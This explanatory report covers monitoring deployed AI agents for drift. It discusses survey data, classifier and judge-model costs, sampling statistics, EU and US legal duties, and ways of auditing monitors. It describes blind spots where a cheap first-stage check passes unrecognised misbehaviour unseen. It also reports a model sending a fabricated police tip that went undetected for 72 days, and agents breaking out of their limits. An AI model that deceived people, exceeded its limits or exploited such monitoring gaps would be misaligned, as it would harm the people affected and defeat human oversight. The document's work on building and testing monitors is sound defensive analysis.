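In November 2026, the security company Abnormal AI published a survey of 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. Nearly half said their organisation was not at all effective at setting and keeping baselines for normal agent behaviour, and about two in five said it was very or extremely effective, according to Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*. About half keep baselines for AI agents, while 76% keep them for people's sign-ins.

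Only about one respondent in ten chose an answer on effectiveness between the extremes. Perhaps those who keep no baselines for agents chose "not at all". IT Brew also reports that 87% of security teams consider baselining mostly or fully in operation, which is harder to reconcile with the other answers. That may be true of sign-ins but can hardly be true of agents. Abnormal AI sells software that monitors behaviour, so it benefits if companies worry about gaps in their monitoring. Patricia Titus, one of its security executives, told IT Brew that organisations often lack a good inventory of their agents, which would leave them unable to set baselines for the agents they don't know about.

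Just over half of the respondents said their organisation typically needs at least four hours to investigate and repair an anomaly after detecting it. Their answers cover every kind of anomaly, including unusual behaviour by employees. The shop has about 170 runs in four hours and needs 1,160 to detect a change as small as a doubling of forbidden refunds, so detection would take longer than a four-hour investigation and repair.

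Security teams also use "behaviour" in a narrower sense. Their tools mostly record which account signed in, which system it reached and which files it opened. An assistant that pays forbidden refunds through its usual account would look normal. Participants in a May 2026 workshop held by the US standards institute NIST said that conventional monitoring of networks, devices and accounts may not capture changes in a model's behaviour, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Probably well below half of companies, therefore, could detect a change in how an agent does its work.

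Older surveys also suggest that monitoring is far from universal. TechTarget's *How leaders can spot AI drift before it hurts the business* cites a 2025 Pacific.ai survey in which 48% of organisations monitored their AI systems for accuracy, drift and misuse. It also cites a Deloitte report finding that only 21% of organisations have mature governance for autonomous AI. Pacific.ai and Deloitte both sell products or advice in this area, and neither figure measures how quickly organisations detect a change.

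NIST's inquiry into the monitoring of deployed AI is more independent, but it collected opinions and published research instead of measuring how common each practice is. Some participants told Rao and colleagues that they wanted agreed thresholds for how far an agent may depart from its baseline before someone reviews it. One participant said that customers have no incentive to pay for monitoring as an extra feature.

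### The case that monitoring cannot yet keep up

*We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) argues that regulators and safety experts assume a monitoring infrastructure that most companies don't have. It describes a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities and check credit histories. Recording every model call, reasoning step and tool call would produce more data than the bank could practically keep and process, and some of the records would belong to other companies that don't share them. Software that detects failures as they happen needs extra computing power, and a person still has to decide whether a flagged decision was defensible or discriminatory.

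They think there is little time to solve these problems. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of agents' tools that can take direct action, such as editing files or moving money, rose from 27% to 65%. Human reviewers are already overworked, and 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout.

Srikumar and Nguyen write that Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which check conversations with Claude for forbidden content such as help with chemical weapons, can raise the cost of running a model by over 20%. That was true of the first generation, which added 23.7%, but Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an increase of about 1% for the newer system. Srikumar and Nguyen mention this fall later in their article.

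Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, explain the saving. They started with a classifier that reads both sides of a conversation. It cost about 50% more than the first generation, or roughly 36% of the cost of running the model. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, at about a third of the price. The small one reads everything and passes on about 10% of exchanges. If the large classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is

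1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units,

and the small classifier accounts for 77% of that. With newer models and faster software, this arrangement cut the original cost by a factor of 5.4. The largest remaining expense was the small classifier, so the researchers replaced it with a probe that reads activations the main model has already computed. The total saving was then more than 40-fold, and 36% divided by 40 is 0.9%, close to Anthropic's figure.

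Monitoring agents takes much more than 1% extra computing, because the monitor has to follow a whole sequence of actions instead of looking for a few forbidden subjects. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its agent monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. OpenAI also runs activation detectors, which need little computing, on every token, and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators that examine tool calls, reasoning and the full course of events. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports a spokesperson's statement that the figure reflects internal research. OpenAI later added monitoring to all tool use by customers of its Astra model, "with significant compute cost", but it gives no percentage. The figure of over 20% is therefore out of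 date for the classifiers that Srikumar and Nguyen cite, but about right for agents at OpenAI, the one company that has published an estimate.

Customers of a closed endpoint cannot access the model's activations, so they have to pay for a second model to read the text. When Anthropic used Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter the inputs of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the cost of running the system rose by about 25%.

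### What it costs to log and score 30,000 runs

The shop's assistant handles about 30,000 runs a month. Suppose each trace contains 20,000 tokens and takes up 100 kilobytes. The following example uses these prices:

- Collecting logs costs $0.50 per gigabyte and storing them $0.03 per gigabyte per month, close to AWS's list prices. The shop keeps them for six months.
- A small judge model costs $1 per million tokens it reads and $5 per million it writes, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did at its launch in October 2025. It writes 200 tokens per verdict.
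- A large judge model costs five times as much.
- An employee costs $40 an hour and needs five minutes per trace.

| Monthly cost | All 30,000 runs | A random 5% (1,500 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Logging and storage | $2 | $0.10 |
| Small judge model | $630 | $32 |
| Large judge model | $3,150 | $158 |
| Employee | $100,000 | $5,000 |

For a business of this size, logging costs almost nothing, and an employee costs about 160 times as much as the small judge. The example leaves out the cost of having engineers set up the system, which may well be more than the cost of the storage and the judge together.

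Logging costs can grow quickly in other systems. Every model call repeats the conversation so far, so a harness that logs each call in full stores the earlier messages again each time. For a ten-step run whose conversation grows evenly to 20,000 tokens, it stores 110,000 tokens, 5.5 times as many as a harness that stores each message once. Long programming sessions can produce far larger logs.

At a million runs a day, about a thousand times the shop's volume, logging would cost roughly $2,000 a month and the small judge $630,000. Human review of even 5% of the traces would take 125,000 hours a month, the work of about 780 full-time employees. Srikumar and Nguyen are therefore right that human review cannot grow with the number of runs.

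### Cheap checks on every run, expensive checks on a sample

Detecting drift doesn't require more human review as the number of runs grows, because the delay formula depends on how many runs are checked, not on their share of the total. A company with a million runs a day could have the small judge score 1,160 random ones for about $24 and detect a rise from 2% to 4% in about a day.

Judges make mistakes, however, which raises the number of runs needed. Suppose the judge misses 20% of forbidden refunds and wrongly flags 5% of the other runs. When the true rate doubles from 2% to 4%, the measured rate rises only from 6.5% to 8%. The company then needs about 5,300 scored runs, which cost about $110.

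Sampling can detect a change in behaviour, but it cannot stop each harmful action. During the day it takes to detect the doubling, the larger company's assistant would pay about 20,000 more forbidden refunds than before. Srikumar and Nguyen want companies to intervene before things go wrong, which requires checking every run before the agent acts.

Srikumar and Nguyen recommend combining the two approaches. Companies would closely monitor an agent that checks loan applications and lightly monitor one that summarises meeting notes. They would also sample, as network engineers do when they log one data packet in a thousand.

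Letting the cheap check decide which runs deserve an expensive one saves money but creates a blind spot. As *Exstill* (2026) points out, the stronger classifier sees only what the cheap one flags. If the assistant starts misbehaving in a way that the cheap check does not recognise, no run of that kind reaches the judge. The shop can guard against this by also scoring a random sample of unflagged runs. If f is the share of runs that the cheap check flags,

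overall rate = f × (bad share among flagged runs) + (1 − f) × (bad share among sampled unflagged runs).

Suppose the check flags 10% of runs, and 15% of the flagged runs and 0.5% of the sampled unflagged runs are bad. The overall rate of bad runs is 0.10 × 15% + 0.90 × 0.5% = 1.95%. If the rate among unflagged runs rose to 2.7%, the overall rate would double, but the figures for flagged runs would not change. Scoring all the flagged runs and 5% of the rest would cost about $91 a month.

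Sampling does not help when the necessary records belong to another company. Pratt and Tanjaya, cited by Rao and colleagues, note that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and that contracts with business customers may also forbid sharing. Srikumar and Nguyen propose a common format for traces that includes rules on access and storage from the start.

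### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act applies its main logging and monitoring duties to "high-risk" systems. As adopted in 2024, Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. Under Article 72, providers must collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. The Act also covers providers based outside the EU if they sell there (amended text compiled by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026).

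These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed them from the original general date of 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. An agent that decides who gets a loan would probably fall under the December 2027 date. The shop's refund assistant is probably not high-risk, so these duties would not apply to it.

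The law firm Cobalt describes monitoring after sale as a continuing obligation, but Article 72 does not say how often a provider must look at its data. A provider could claim to comply whether it analyses its logs every minute or every quarter. US federal agencies also have a duty of continuous monitoring, under a White House budget office memorandum cited by Rao and colleagues. A participant in one of their workshops asked whether "continuous" really means continuous.

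Where the law sets a frequency, it is usually for audits. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. If a yearly audit were the only safeguard, the next audit would come an average of six months after a change, compared with 45 days if audits were quarterly.

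None of these rules requires a company to detect a change within a stated time. Incident-reporting deadlines start only once the company knows about the incident. Article 73 of the AI Act generally gives providers up to 15 days after they become aware of a serious incident, and California's SB 53, passed in 2025, gives large developers 15 days from discovery. A company with poor monitoring may discover fewer incidents and so have less to report. A limit on detection time would remove that advantage, but regulators would need a way to measure detection time.

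The six-month minimum for logs could still help investigators. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, reports that a model from Anthropic sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026. Anthropic said the incident went undetected for 72 days. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days would have had no record of the incident by the time it was discovered.

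### Auditing the monitor

Another participant in NIST's workshops asked how anyone could trust a company's internal compliance monitoring. An alarm covers only the agents connected to it. An auditor can compare the list of monitored agents with the list of agents in use, find out who raised an alarm threshold and why, and review a sample of the alerts that staff dismissed. But outside evaluations are often one-off, as a participant noted, so the auditor may be gone when an agent changes.

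Auditors could combine these strengths by testing the monitoring itself. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and evaluate highly capable agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies recommend that independent auditors assess a company's monitoring and incident detection, and that people and AI systems try to defeat its monitors. They also recommend that companies plant decoys that reveal when an agent has gained access it shouldn't have. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the practices can also apply to deployers.

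These practices focus on agents that break out of their limits, but auditors could test for drift similarly, by making deliberate changes. At the shop, an auditor could run a copy of the assistant with invented customers and a dummy payment account, and send its traces to the real monitor. On unannounced days, the auditor would lower the reasoning setting, replace the model, plant a misleading note in memory or reword the courier's tracking page. For each change, the auditor would record how long the alarm took, whether staff identified the right cause and how long they took to restore the old behaviour.

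The copy needs its own baseline and enough runs. If the auditor mixed 50 altered runs into 1,000 normal ones, the overall figures would hardly change, so a failure to notice would be little evidence of how well the monitor works. In some tests, the auditor should announce a new release but leave the assistant unchanged, because staff who expect a change may blame the release for ordinary variation. In others, the auditor should introduce the change over several weeks, because a rolling baseline can hide slow drift.

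If the monitor detects all ten changes the auditor introduces, its true detection rate for changes of that kind could still be as low as 74%, because a monitor with that rate would detect all ten about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰). If it detects all of twenty, the lower limit is 86%. The company may also tune its monitor to the changes it saw last time, so the auditor has to vary them.

A monitor can also break the day after an audit, for example when an update renames a field in the logs. To check for this, the shop can insert one invented trace containing a forbidden refund each day and alert staff if the monitor has not flagged it within an hour. The shop should leave these traces out of its statistics. At the prices above, scoring them costs about two cents a day.
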